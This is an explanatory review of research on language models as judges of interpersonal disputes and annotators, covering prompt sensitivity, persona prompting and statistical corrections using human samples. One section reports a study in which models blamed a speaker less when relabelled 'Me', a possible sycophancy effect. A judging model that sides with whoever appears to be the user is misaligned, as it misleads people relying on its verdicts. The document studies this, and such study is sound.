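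The 9.2% also depends on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. In a check on 59 replies, its five-way labels matched those of two human coders only 48% and 56% of the time. It found no verdict in 40% of these replies, while the coders found none in 15% to 19%. Missed verdicts alone can't explain the fall. GPT-4.1-mini found no verdict in 21% of replies to the original posts, and even if all of those had blamed the narrator, the 9.2% would have risen only to about 30%.

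The coder was much more reliable at judging whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.90 against the two people. Removing the instructions moved 775 verdicts from blame to no blame and 100 the other way. A researcher studying what chatbots tell ordinary users would want the replies without instructions, since few users supply a list of labels. Someone using a model to annotate disputes needs the instructions, even though they cause much of the blame in the model's verdicts.

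A different coder could make the opposite mistake and make models look more decisive than they are. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with two trained annotators on 198 model replies about moral dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini recognised support and opposition nearly as well as people did, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal.

### Reasoning and newer models

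Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek were only slightly more consistent across prompts when they used extended reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared models with and without it on three prompts: the standard one, one that asked for the explanation before the verdict, and one that put the instructions in the system prompt. Claude gave the same verdict to all three in 69.2% of cases with reasoning and 67.8% without. The figures for DeepSeek were 61.3% and 58.6%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

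Elkins and Chun found that reasoning helped more in a different test. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, and asked whether the models agreed that the person "should" or "should not" do it. Pairs of models agreed with each other 73% of the time on the positive statements and 59% on the negative ones. Across these two phrasings and two more complicated ones, Grok 4.1's support for an action varied by an average of 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 points with it.

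The simple choice between "agree" and "disagree" exaggerated some of this instability. Human coders found that 38% of the answers counted as support for an action did not support it, often because the model's own explanation opposed it. The models had to answer before explaining, which may have made such contradictions more common.

More recently, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* tested ten frontier models, in 23 configurations, on 20 dilemmas. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions. Reasoning moved that score 0.70 points closer to zero. All 23 configurations showed some bias from the form of the answer, though Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases with maximum reasoning.

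Balancing the questions doesn't always remove the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 on the same scale, which looks almost unbiased. But the model still strongly favoured whichever answer endorsed the statement in the question when the experiment replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order and meaning.

A better approach was to let the models state their decision in their own words and have a second model record it. Two recorders agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both coded, and the results closely followed the models' numerical ratings of the same actions. The prompt asked the model to decide between two courses of action, which may explain why these answers were coded more reliably than free-form replies to AITA posts. A researcher can probably drop the answer labels safely, as long as the prompt still asks for a decision.

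### A speaker called "Me"

The verdict can also depend on who appears to be telling the story, even when the wording of the dispute stays the same. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026) gave four models arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They asked which speaker's behaviour was more problematic, with the speakers' names as the answer options. Then they replaced the attacker's username with "Me" in the transcript and the options.

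The models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time under the username and 58.5% under "Me". When the researchers hid the attack and left only the argument that led up to it, the figures were 48.2% and 38.3%. With the attack visible, the models recognised it about equally often under both labels (75.8% and 75.0%), so they do not seem to have blamed "Me" less because they missed the attack.

Most of the average drop in blame comes from two small models. With the attack visible, blame fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by 2.1 for GPT-4.1 mini. The label "Me" is also ambiguous, because a model that gives this answer could be referring to itself. Some of the drop may come from models avoiding that answer rather than siding with the narrator.

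When models were asked the related question of who had made the attack, calling an innocent speaker "Me" raised their accuracy by 13 points in two-person conversations but not in six-person ones. This would be expected if models were avoiding "Me", because ruling out one of two speakers leaves only the attacker. Whatever the cause, researchers should be careful when comparing first-person complaints with transcripts that use names, because the label alone could make the writer appear to behave less badly in the complaints.

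### Judges and debaters

The role a prompt gives a model can affect how often it takes a side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas. The models answered the dilemmas directly, with the option of calling the matter debatable, and also judged between a short argument for each side, with the option of declaring a tie. The share of neutral answers was 34 to 69 percentage points lower when they judged, depending on the model.

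The question changed along with the role. A judge may choose the better-written argument without believing that its side is right. When the models scored each argument separately, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 13 points more often than when it answered directly, because it gave both sides the same score more often. Mistral 7B was neutral 58 points less often. A researcher who wants to measure a model's verdict on a dispute should therefore ask about the dispute itself.

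Researchers who have models debate each other must also choose a format for the debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 most contested posts from early 2025. In one format, the models answered at the same time, saw each other's answers and could then revise their own. GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3.1% of these debates, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

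When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 kept to its own verdict less and tended to adopt the one it had just read, which Claude did not. The two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 did. If a study reported the verdict of a "panel" after such a debate, that verdict would partly reflect the order in which the models answered.

Gemini's verdicts in the first round of the simultaneous debates differed from those it gave alone, even though it had not yet seen another debater's answer. The table compares the models' verdicts in these two settings, using the usual two-way coding.

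| Model | Narrators blamed when judging alone | Narrators blamed in the first round of a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 10–13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33–34% | 33–36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63–64% | 41–42% |

At that point, the only difference was that the prompt described a debate. This lowered Gemini's rate of blame by more than 20 points, mostly because Gemini faulted both sides less often.

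### People also respond to wording

Defenders of model verdicts can reply that human answers depend on wording too. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked half its respondents about Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half about Gore first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses the poll as an example of how question order can change people's answers, sometimes dramatically. Survey researchers kept asking people questions, but learned to vary the order and test the wording.

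The reply is reasonable, but models may be more sensitive than people to how a question is presented. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* reports that Cheung and colleagues found models contradicted themselves between "approve" and "oppose" questions far more than human sensitivity to framing would suggest. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer options moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes order effects in human surveys as generally modest. However, all the models it tested were built on one small model, and its human evidence came from earlier surveys that asked other questions. Schröder and colleagues found that models can also change their answers too little when a small rewording changes a scenario's meaning.

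Only models judged van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites, so there is no human figure to compare with the 24.3%. A count of flipped verdicts could also mislead, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict will flip whenever opinion crosses 50%, even if opinion has barely changed.

A fair test would show people and models the same versions of the same disputes, with the same answer options. Each person would see only one version of a dispute, chosen at random, so that they couldn't remember an earlier answer and repeat it. The researcher would then compare how much the share of "at fault" verdicts changed between versions for people and for each model. Some change is certain to appear by chance. With 100 people per version and opinion evenly divided, the two shares would differ by about 5.6 points on average even if the wording had no effect. The researcher can remove this chance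 component by calculating

average of d² − average of s²

where d is the difference between the two shares for a dispute and s is the standard error of that difference. If the result were clearly larger for a model than for people, the model would be more sensitive to wording.

Some studies use parts of this design. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models almost identically worded scenarios and reversed the answer labels for the models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 20 people on three variations it had also given to models, and all three made people more willing to accept breaking a rule. But those variations added considerations that might properly affect a moral judgment, so they don't test wording alone.

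The human results would also show which changes a model should reproduce. If people blame a narrator more when they read the story in the third person, a model standing in for them should do the same. Moving instructions to a system prompt has no equivalent in a human survey, so a resulting change in verdict is measurement error. Researchers can limit this error by choosing several reasonable prompts before seeing any results, running all of them on the same disputes, and reporting how much the downstream estimate varies.

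## Whose judgment the model is supposed to stand for

Any comparison between a model and people depends on which people are chosen. One AITA post has the title "AITA for calling my fat friend fat after she called me a twig?" Chen and colleagues found that 54% of the verdicts in its comments put the narrator at fault and 46% did not. They also had a language model rate how sure each commenter sounded. Of those who cleared the narrator, 90% sounded certain, compared with 39% of those who blamed the narrator.

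This quarrel could have at least four human answers. The forum's official label is a single verdict, and with opinion this close it could have gone either way. Among commenters, 54% blame the narrator and 46% don't. A representative survey might find that 40% of the public blame the narrator, and three ethicists applying a written definition of fault might all blame both friends. If the official label cleared the narrator and a model answers "at fault", the model is wrong by that label but agrees with 54% of commenters, 40% of the public and all three ethicists.

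### Who judges on AITA

Reddit users are anonymous, but people who post on AITA often give their age and gender, as in "F29". Hou and colleagues used these details to determine the age and gender of commenters who had also posted about a conflict of their own. Women wrote 81% of the comments in the study. The median commenter was 26, and only about one in ten was over 38. They could establish age and gender for only about 4% of the forum's users, so the rest may be different.

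The gender mix matters because commenters are more lenient towards narrators of their own gender. This happens mainly in quarrels between a man and a woman, where sharing the narrator's gender made a commenter 5.4 percentage points more likely to clear the narrator. When both parties had the same gender, it made no detectable difference. If women write a share w of the comments, this leniency favours female narrators over male ones by roughly

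5.4 × w − 5.4 × (1 − w)

percentage points. With w at 0.81, that is a little over 3 points, and with equal numbers of men and women it would be zero. A model that matched AITA perfectly would reproduce this tilt, and a researcher who took AITA for the general public would report it as something people do.

### Votes and visible verdicts

AITA's verdicts also depend on the people who vote on comments. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, explain that the forum asks users to upvote verdicts they agree with and to keep downvotes for spam, abuse and off-topic remarks. They describe the official verdict as the label whose comments have the most upvotes in total, whereas Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe it as the label in the top comment. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so researchers can't tell who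 the voters were. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, partly because the leading verdict tends to attract more votes.

In an experiment published in 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how much other people's verdicts matter. Each of the 2,159 participants read two of 135 AITA disputes and gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some then saw how the forum's commenters had split, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group sorted the disputes by topic instead. Everyone then judged the same disputes again.

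In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed their verdict or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% among people who saw the split, 10.6% among those who saw the certainty ratings, and 12.1% among those who saw both. When people learned from the split that they were in the minority, 27.3% of their judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. Nobody had given them any argument or new fact about the dispute. All three displays also made some people more confident.

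When people saw both kinds of information, the views of those in the majority weakened less often if their own side was at least as certain as the other (4.0% against 11.7%). Among those in the minority, the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the 135 disputes were closely divided, so a typical AITA post, on which most commenters agree, would probably unsettle fewer people.

On the forum itself, Goglia and colleagues found no such pull towards agreement. They compared comments from before and after the official verdict appears, at 18 hours, in 4,695 discussions. Commenters remained about as divided afterwards. Fewer of them gave a verdict, and the share choosing each verdict changed only slightly, rising for some labels and falling for others.

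The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues asked the same person twice and required an answer each time, while Goglia and colleagues compared different people, who chose whether to comment. Someone who agrees with a published verdict may see no point in repeating it. People who commented before the 18-hour mark could also read earlier comments, so their judgments weren't independent.

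A model that receives only the post has the same information as a person who reads only the post, so the first verdicts in the experiment would be a fairer benchmark for it than AITA's official labels. About half of the participants were men and their average age was 38.7, so they differed a good deal from the commenters Hou and colleagues identified. But they came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and were not a representative sample of any country.

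### Whether models agree more with some groups

If a benchmark includes people from several groups, a model could match one group better than another. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested this on four datasets that record who gave each label. Two covered toxic comments, one covered offensive comments and one covered polite emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using three prompts each, produced about 75,000 labels. The researchers checked whether each annotator's gender, race and education predicted agreement with the model.

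These characteristics made little difference. The estimated chance of agreeing with a given group stayed between 46% and 55%, and no group was favoured throughout. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much the annotators disagreed with one another was a far stronger predictor. Brown and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy,

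H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

where p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x and n is the number of labels. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.72 if they split 80 to 20, and 1 if they split evenly. Part of its effect is simple arithmetic, since no single answer can match more than half of an evenly divided group.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. A later study that used some of the same data is less reassuring. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate offensiveness, politeness and intimacy on five-point scales. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five answers with the spread of answers in each group:

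fit = 1 − D / 4

Here D is the average number of scale steps the model's probability would have to move to reproduce the group's answers. The models fitted White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. For chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, the average gap in fit between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step.

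That is also a modest gap, so the two studies' numbers differ less than their conclusions. The studies also grouped people differently. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one group. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black annotators rated emails as slightly more polite than average, and Asian annotators rated them as less polite by almost the same amount. Merging the two groups would largely hide both differences.

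### Equal agreement can hide a flattened group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn that models used in place of people can misportray and flatten identity groups. A model misportrays a group if its answers differ from what the group's members would say, for instance by following a stereotype. It flattens the group if its answers vary less than the members' do.

A model can flatten the differences within a group and still pass the test that Brown and colleagues used. Suppose 52% of men and 48% of women find a remark offensive, and a model always calls it offensive. The model agrees with 52% of the men and 48% of the women, so it hardly favours either group. But anyone who used its answers to describe women would report that all of them found the remark offensive, when fewer than half did. Agreement with individual annotators measures whether a model leans towards one group, but to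 detect flattening, a researcher has to compare the spread of answers within each group.

Misportrayal can also depend on the prompt. The models that Brown and colleagues tested were not told to imitate a group, and they gave one answer for everybody. When a model is told to answer *as* a woman or *as* a Black annotator, its answer also depends on assumptions about how that group differs from others, and those assumptions may be wrong.

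### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Researchers call this instruction demographic persona prompting. It uses the same kind of profile that researchers use to simulate a participant. If it worked, one model could supply separate verdicts for each group in a population.

Occhipinti and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. Four women and four men rated a Reddit comment that attacked politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The table shows their ratings beside the probabilities from the model Llama 70B.

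| Rater | 1 (not offensive at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, answering as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, answering as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The women and the men had the same average rating, 2.5. With the two profiles, the model's averages were 1.2 and about 2.5, a gender gap that these eight people didn't have. It also put 84% of its probability for women on a single answer, although one of the four women had found the comment very offensive. Eight people are far too few to describe men and women in general, but similar errors appear across the full dataset of 43,402 ratings. The next table shows differences between groups in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the averages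 that Occhipinti and colleagues report for people and for chat models.

| Comparison | Difference among people | Difference the profiles produced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Politeness, Black minus Asian | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The models came close to the human ratings on intimacy. On offensiveness, they exaggerated a real difference between Black and White annotators and produced one between women and men that was absent from the human ratings. On politeness, they reversed the difference between Black and Asian annotators. A researcher without human ratings could not tell which of these results to believe.

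A profile can bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without the model having captured the group's view. Without a profile, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to the human ones, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. For offensiveness, profiles tended to raise chat models' ratings and move them further from the human ones. Asking a chat model to answer as a Black annotator made its ratings fit Black annotators' ratings worse, by 0.074, than giving it no profile.

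Profiles improved the fit for every group in the versions of these models without chat training. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that chat training causes the problem. Larger models fitted people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. All the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models of late 2026 might do better.

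There is less evidence on moral judgments, and it suggests that profiles have weak effects. In the whistleblower study, Wu and Dreher gave models profiles stating a person's age, gender and whether they were a student, and the answers barely changed. That would be correct if these groups also barely differ on whistleblowing. Russo and colleagues found that profiles of commenters' ages and genders didn't help on AITA disputes. This makes sense if people of the same age and gender disagree about most quarrels, because the profile then leaves out whatever divides them. A sample of human verdicts can correct the estimates for separate groups, but only if it includes enough people from each.

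### Experts, crowdworkers and the people concerned

Even without demographic differences, a model's score can depend on how much training the human judges it is compared with have had. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The 21 rating questions included how far the helper validated the other person's emotions. The raters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, three communication specialists who also co-wrote the paper, and a larger group of crowdworkers.

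The table shows weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales in which a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one step. The first four rows are medians over all 21 questions. The last two rows cover six questions for which the people seeking help gave their own ratings.

| Who is compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.58 |
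| The experts and the model | 0.60 |
| The experts and the crowdworkers | 0.33 |
| The crowdworkers and the model | 0.30 |
| The people seeking help and the crowdworkers | 0.33 |
| The people seeking help and the experts | 0.11 |

The model's ratings look about as reliable as a trained person's when compared with experts' ratings, but poor when compared with crowdworkers'. On whether a reply would make someone feel understood, the model's kappa was 0.53 with the experts and 0.06 with the crowdworkers. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumar and colleagues conclude that models approach the reliability of experts and exceed that of crowdworkers, which follows if the experts' judgments of empathy are the right standard.

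The model also had help matching the experts, because its prompt contained the researchers' own account of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The comparison also used the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, so 0.60 against 0.58 doesn't mean the model outdid them.

Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagreed because they read the same reply differently. One helper told a troubled partner, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the partner's problem as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others took the remark as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding.

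The experts' reading may be better founded in theory, but the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to those of the people who had asked for help. Kumar and colleagues caution that these last two groups may simply have rated generously. Generosity can't explain all of their agreement, because kappa is 0 when two sets of ratings vary independently, however high both are. But it could explain part of the experts' low kappa, since weighted kappa also falls when one group rates more strictly than the other.

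Agreement among the experts gives a rough ceiling for the model, and it has to be measured for each question. Pairs of experts had kappas between 0.11 and 0.41 on how fluent a reply was, so the model's 0.27 may be due more to a vague question than to poor judgment. The experts' kappas were between 0.35 and 0.51 on whether the helper dismissed the other person's emotions, while the model's was 0.17, which looks like a real weakness. A kappa of 0.27 would be a bad result on practical advice, where the experts reached 0.69 or more.

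The experts set the ceiling, however, and someone with a different question needs different judges. A counselling service that wants to check its volunteers against a training manual can reasonably use experts as the benchmark. If it wants to know whether callers felt understood, it should compare the model with the callers' own ratings.

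## Whether a sample of human verdicts can correct the model's

Once researchers have decided whose verdicts they want to measure, they can collect a random sample of those verdicts and use it to correct the model's. This middle position treats the model as a biased instrument whose bias researchers can measure, so they don't have to assume it is small.

### The simplest corrected estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would blame the narrator in a large collection of disputes. The model judges all of them, and both people and the model judge a random sample. With "at fault" counted as 1 and "not at fault" as 0, the corrected estimate is

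average model verdict over all disputes + average of (human verdict − model verdict) in the sample

The average difference between human and model verdicts in a random sample is, apart from chance, the same as in the whole collection. Adding that difference to the model's average therefore removes the model's bias, whatever its size or direction.

The conservative judge blames half of the narrators whom people would blame and clears 98% of the rest. If people would blame 40% of the narrators in 10,000 disputes, this judge would blame 21.2%. People and the judge then both give verdicts on 500 more disputes, drawn at random from the same source. The table shows the results expected on average.

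| | People: at fault | People: not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: at fault | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Model: not at fault | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

People blame 94 more narrators than the model does, which is 18.8% of 500. The corrected estimate is 21.2 + 18.8, or 40.0%.

A real sample would rarely give exactly 18.8 points, so the estimate needs a standard error:

√(s_d² / n + s_m² / N)

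Here s_d² is the variance of the difference between the human and model verdicts, n is the 500 disputes that both judged, s_m² is the variance of the model's verdicts, and N is the 10,000 disputes that only the model judged. With s_d² at 0.177 and s_m² at 0.167, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. The 500 human verdicts alone would also give an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of √(0.24 / 500), or about 2.2 points.

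Without the model, the researcher would need about 650 human verdicts to get down to 1.9 points, so using the model saved about 150 verdicts. At the crowdworker rate in the study of election posts, about $130 per 1,000 posts, those would have cost about $20, though a long quarrel takes more time to judge than a post.

This is the simplest case of a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They note that the version for averages is an old tool from survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. The general method also covers medians and regression coefficients.

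### How much a better model helps

In the example, about 95% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 disputes that people judged, so running the model on a million disputes instead of 10,000 would hardly reduce it. A model whose verdicts differed from people's more consistently would help. If a model rated every act exactly one point too harshly, a single human rating would correct it. Yes-or-no verdicts can't be wrong in such a regular way, because a biased judge is right about some cases and wrong about others.

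The next table shows the same calculation for other judges, again with 500 human verdicts, 10,000 model verdicts and a true rate of 40%. Cheng and colleagues measured the error rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on AITA posts. The last row is for a hypothetical, more accurate judge.

| Judge | Faults caught | Innocents cleared | Standard error, in points | Equivalent human verdicts | Equivalent with a tuned weight |
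|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative judge | 50% | 98% | 1.9 | 650 | 730 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 2.1 | 560 | 660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 79% | 2.7 | 320 | 510 |
| More accurate judge | 90% | 95% | 1.3 | 1,470 | 1,630 |

With Llama 3 8B, the simple correction gives an unbiased estimate, but it is less precise than an estimate from the 500 human verdicts alone because the model's verdicts add more noise than information.

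The remedy in the last column comes from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the model an adjustable weight λ:

average human verdict in the sample + λ × (average model verdict over all disputes − average model verdict in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human verdicts alone. The method sets λ from the data to minimize the standard error. The best value here is about 0.66 for the conservative judge and 0.16 for Llama 3 8B. *PPI++* reports that the tuned version is "essentially never worse" than either the human verdicts alone or the simple correction.

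### Correcting a comparison between groups

Many studies compare groups, and a single overall correction can't fix an error in the difference between groups. The judge described earlier catches 35% of faults between flatmates but 80% of faults over loans. Its blame rates are 15.2% for flatmates and 17.6% for loans, while the human rates are 40% and 20%. Adding the same number of points to both of the judge's rates wouldn't change the difference between them, so the comparison would still be wrong.

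If people judge 250 disputes from each group, the researcher can correct each rate separately. The expected corrections are 24.8 points for flatmates and 2.4 for loans, which restore the true gap of 20 points. With 5,000 model verdicts per group, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 for an estimate from the human verdicts alone.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions with many explanatory variables. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each verdict with

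g + (R / π) × (h − g)

where g is a prediction of the human verdict, h is the human verdict itself, R is 1 if people judged the dispute and 0 if they didn't, and π is the chance that the dispute had of being chosen for human judgment. The researcher then runs the regression on these adjusted verdicts.

In the simplest case, g is the model's verdict. Suppose people judge 500 of the 10,000 disputes, chosen at random, so π is 0.05 and each chosen dispute stands for 20. A chosen dispute in which only people blame the narrator gets the value 0 + 20 × 1 = 20, and one in which only the model does gets 1 − 20 = −19. Every other dispute keeps the model's verdict. If the sample matches the first table, it contains 100 disputes of the first kind and 6 of the second. The values then add up to the model's 2,120 verdicts of fault plus 20 × (100 − 6), which is 4,000, or 40% of 10,000. A value of 20 means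 nothing as a verdict on one dispute, but the averages and regression coefficients calculated from these values are right.

Egami and colleagues usually obtain g from a separate statistical model that predicts the human verdict from the language model's verdict and other facts about the text. To keep it from memorising the human verdicts, they train it on some of the disputes and use its predictions for the others.

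### What these methods assume

Neither method assumes that the language model is accurate. Their assumptions concern how the researcher collected the human verdicts.

Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the disputes people judged and the ones they didn't come from the same distribution, and that the model's verdicts don't depend on the human verdicts used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the second assumption holds, while poor predictions only make it less efficient.

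A researcher could easily break the second assumption by accident. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the 500 disputes that people have judged and keeps the one whose verdicts best match theirs. Part of that match will be luck, so the model will agree with people more on those 500 disputes than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of human verdicts to choose the prompt and another to correct the result. Fang and colleagues give similar advice about checking accuracy, and tell researchers to keep the human-labelled texts out of the prompt's examples.

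Design-based supervised learning requires the researcher to know each dispute's chance of being chosen for human judgment, and every dispute must have some chance. The chances needn't be equal, so a researcher can sample more heavily from a small group of interest. But if the human judges only receive posts of under 300 words, their verdicts provide no information about how the model errs on longer ones.

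### Intervals that miss the true value

Correction also changes how accurately a study reports its uncertainty. If a study were repeated many times, its 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. The share that actually contain it is called coverage.

Without correction, the conservative judge's estimate of 21.2% would have a 95% interval of roughly 20.4% to 22.0%, because the calculation accounts for sampling error but not the model's mistakes. The true rate is 40%, so intervals calculated this way would almost never contain it, however large the study. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

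In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (March 2026), Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić tested this on ratings by real people. They had eight models rate how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. The prompts gave instructions alone, instructions with a few rated examples, or instructions to answer as a person with a given profile. They compared the models' results with the average human ratings in groups defined by gender, race, age and education.

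None of the 48 combinations of model, prompt and task reached the target coverage. The best reached 0.73, and the median was 0.45 for politeness and 0.09 for offensiveness. All the reported values are multiples of one eleventh, so each is probably the share of 11 groups whose average fell inside the model's interval, and 0.09 would be one group. Mistral Large 3, given only instructions, missed the human figures for offensiveness by an average of 67 percentage points.

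The exact values are uncertain, because a separate analysis of GPT-5.2 by age group found average coverage of 88% to 93% for politeness, while the larger comparison reported 36% to 64% for the same model. On offensiveness, GPT-5.2 did badly in both, with coverage of 12% to 53% in the age analysis, depending on the prompt.

Correction with 200 human ratings out of 1,000 raised average coverage across the age groups to 95% for both tasks. For people over 50, however, coverage on politeness was only 85%. A random sample of 200 contained only about nine ratings from that group. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested a version that identifies which groups the model misjudges most and collects more ratings from them. With about 12 ratings from the over-50s, it reached 95%. But each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only 17 successes against 19, and both methods used too few ratings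 from older people to support much of a conclusion about them.

### How often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions

Poor coverage matters most when it changes a study's conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the result from the human labels as correct.

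By their measure, researchers would have reached a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases with the best models and 50% with the smallest, compared with 53% using random labels. The measure averages two error rates. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

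Baumann and colleagues call these errors "LLM hacking", whether the researcher intends them or not. A researcher could easily produce them on purpose, because for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

Two features of the study make it harder to apply these rates to disputes. The study counts a conclusion as wrong if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, although the two results are practically the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. The researchers also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the human labels are unusually clean and the study doesn't show what would happen with contested disputes. GPT-4o was among the strongest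 models tested, so the models of late 2026 may do better.

High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some model labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure, but the conclusions drawn from them were wrong half the time. Yang and Wang's comparison of models on two large sets of exam questions helps explain why. Models with similar scores still gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions, or 16% to 38% among the stronger models.

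Two models whose verdicts each match people's on 90% of disputes can disagree with each other on up to 20% of them, so a study's result can depend on which model the researcher picked.

Yang and Wang found an example when they repeated a study of Russian state television. Human coders had found that its broadcasts were more likely to link officials to good economic news than to bad. Some models reproduced this result, but with others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news.

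Correction reduces this dependence because, whichever model is used, the quantity being estimated is the result the human labels would give. A worse model makes the interval wider.

### What correction costs

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available still gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Confidence-driven inference, which concentrates human labelling on texts the model probably got wrong and then corrects the estimate, reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially.

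However, the corrected methods missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this is unavoidable if the confidence interval is to reflect the real uncertainty. In the comparison of flatmates and loans, the corrected gap had a standard error of 3.3 points, so a researcher would miss a true gap of 5 points about two times in three. Uncorrected model verdicts would have a much smaller standard error and so would produce a significant result more often, but that result might be wrong.

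On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any of the corrections, which is more awkward for the middle position. Without a model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. This seems to conflict with the worked example, in which the model added the equivalent of 150 human verdicts. But some of the datasets had fewer than 2,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered more than half of those texts and left the model little to add. A weak model can also add noise, as Llama 3 8B did above.

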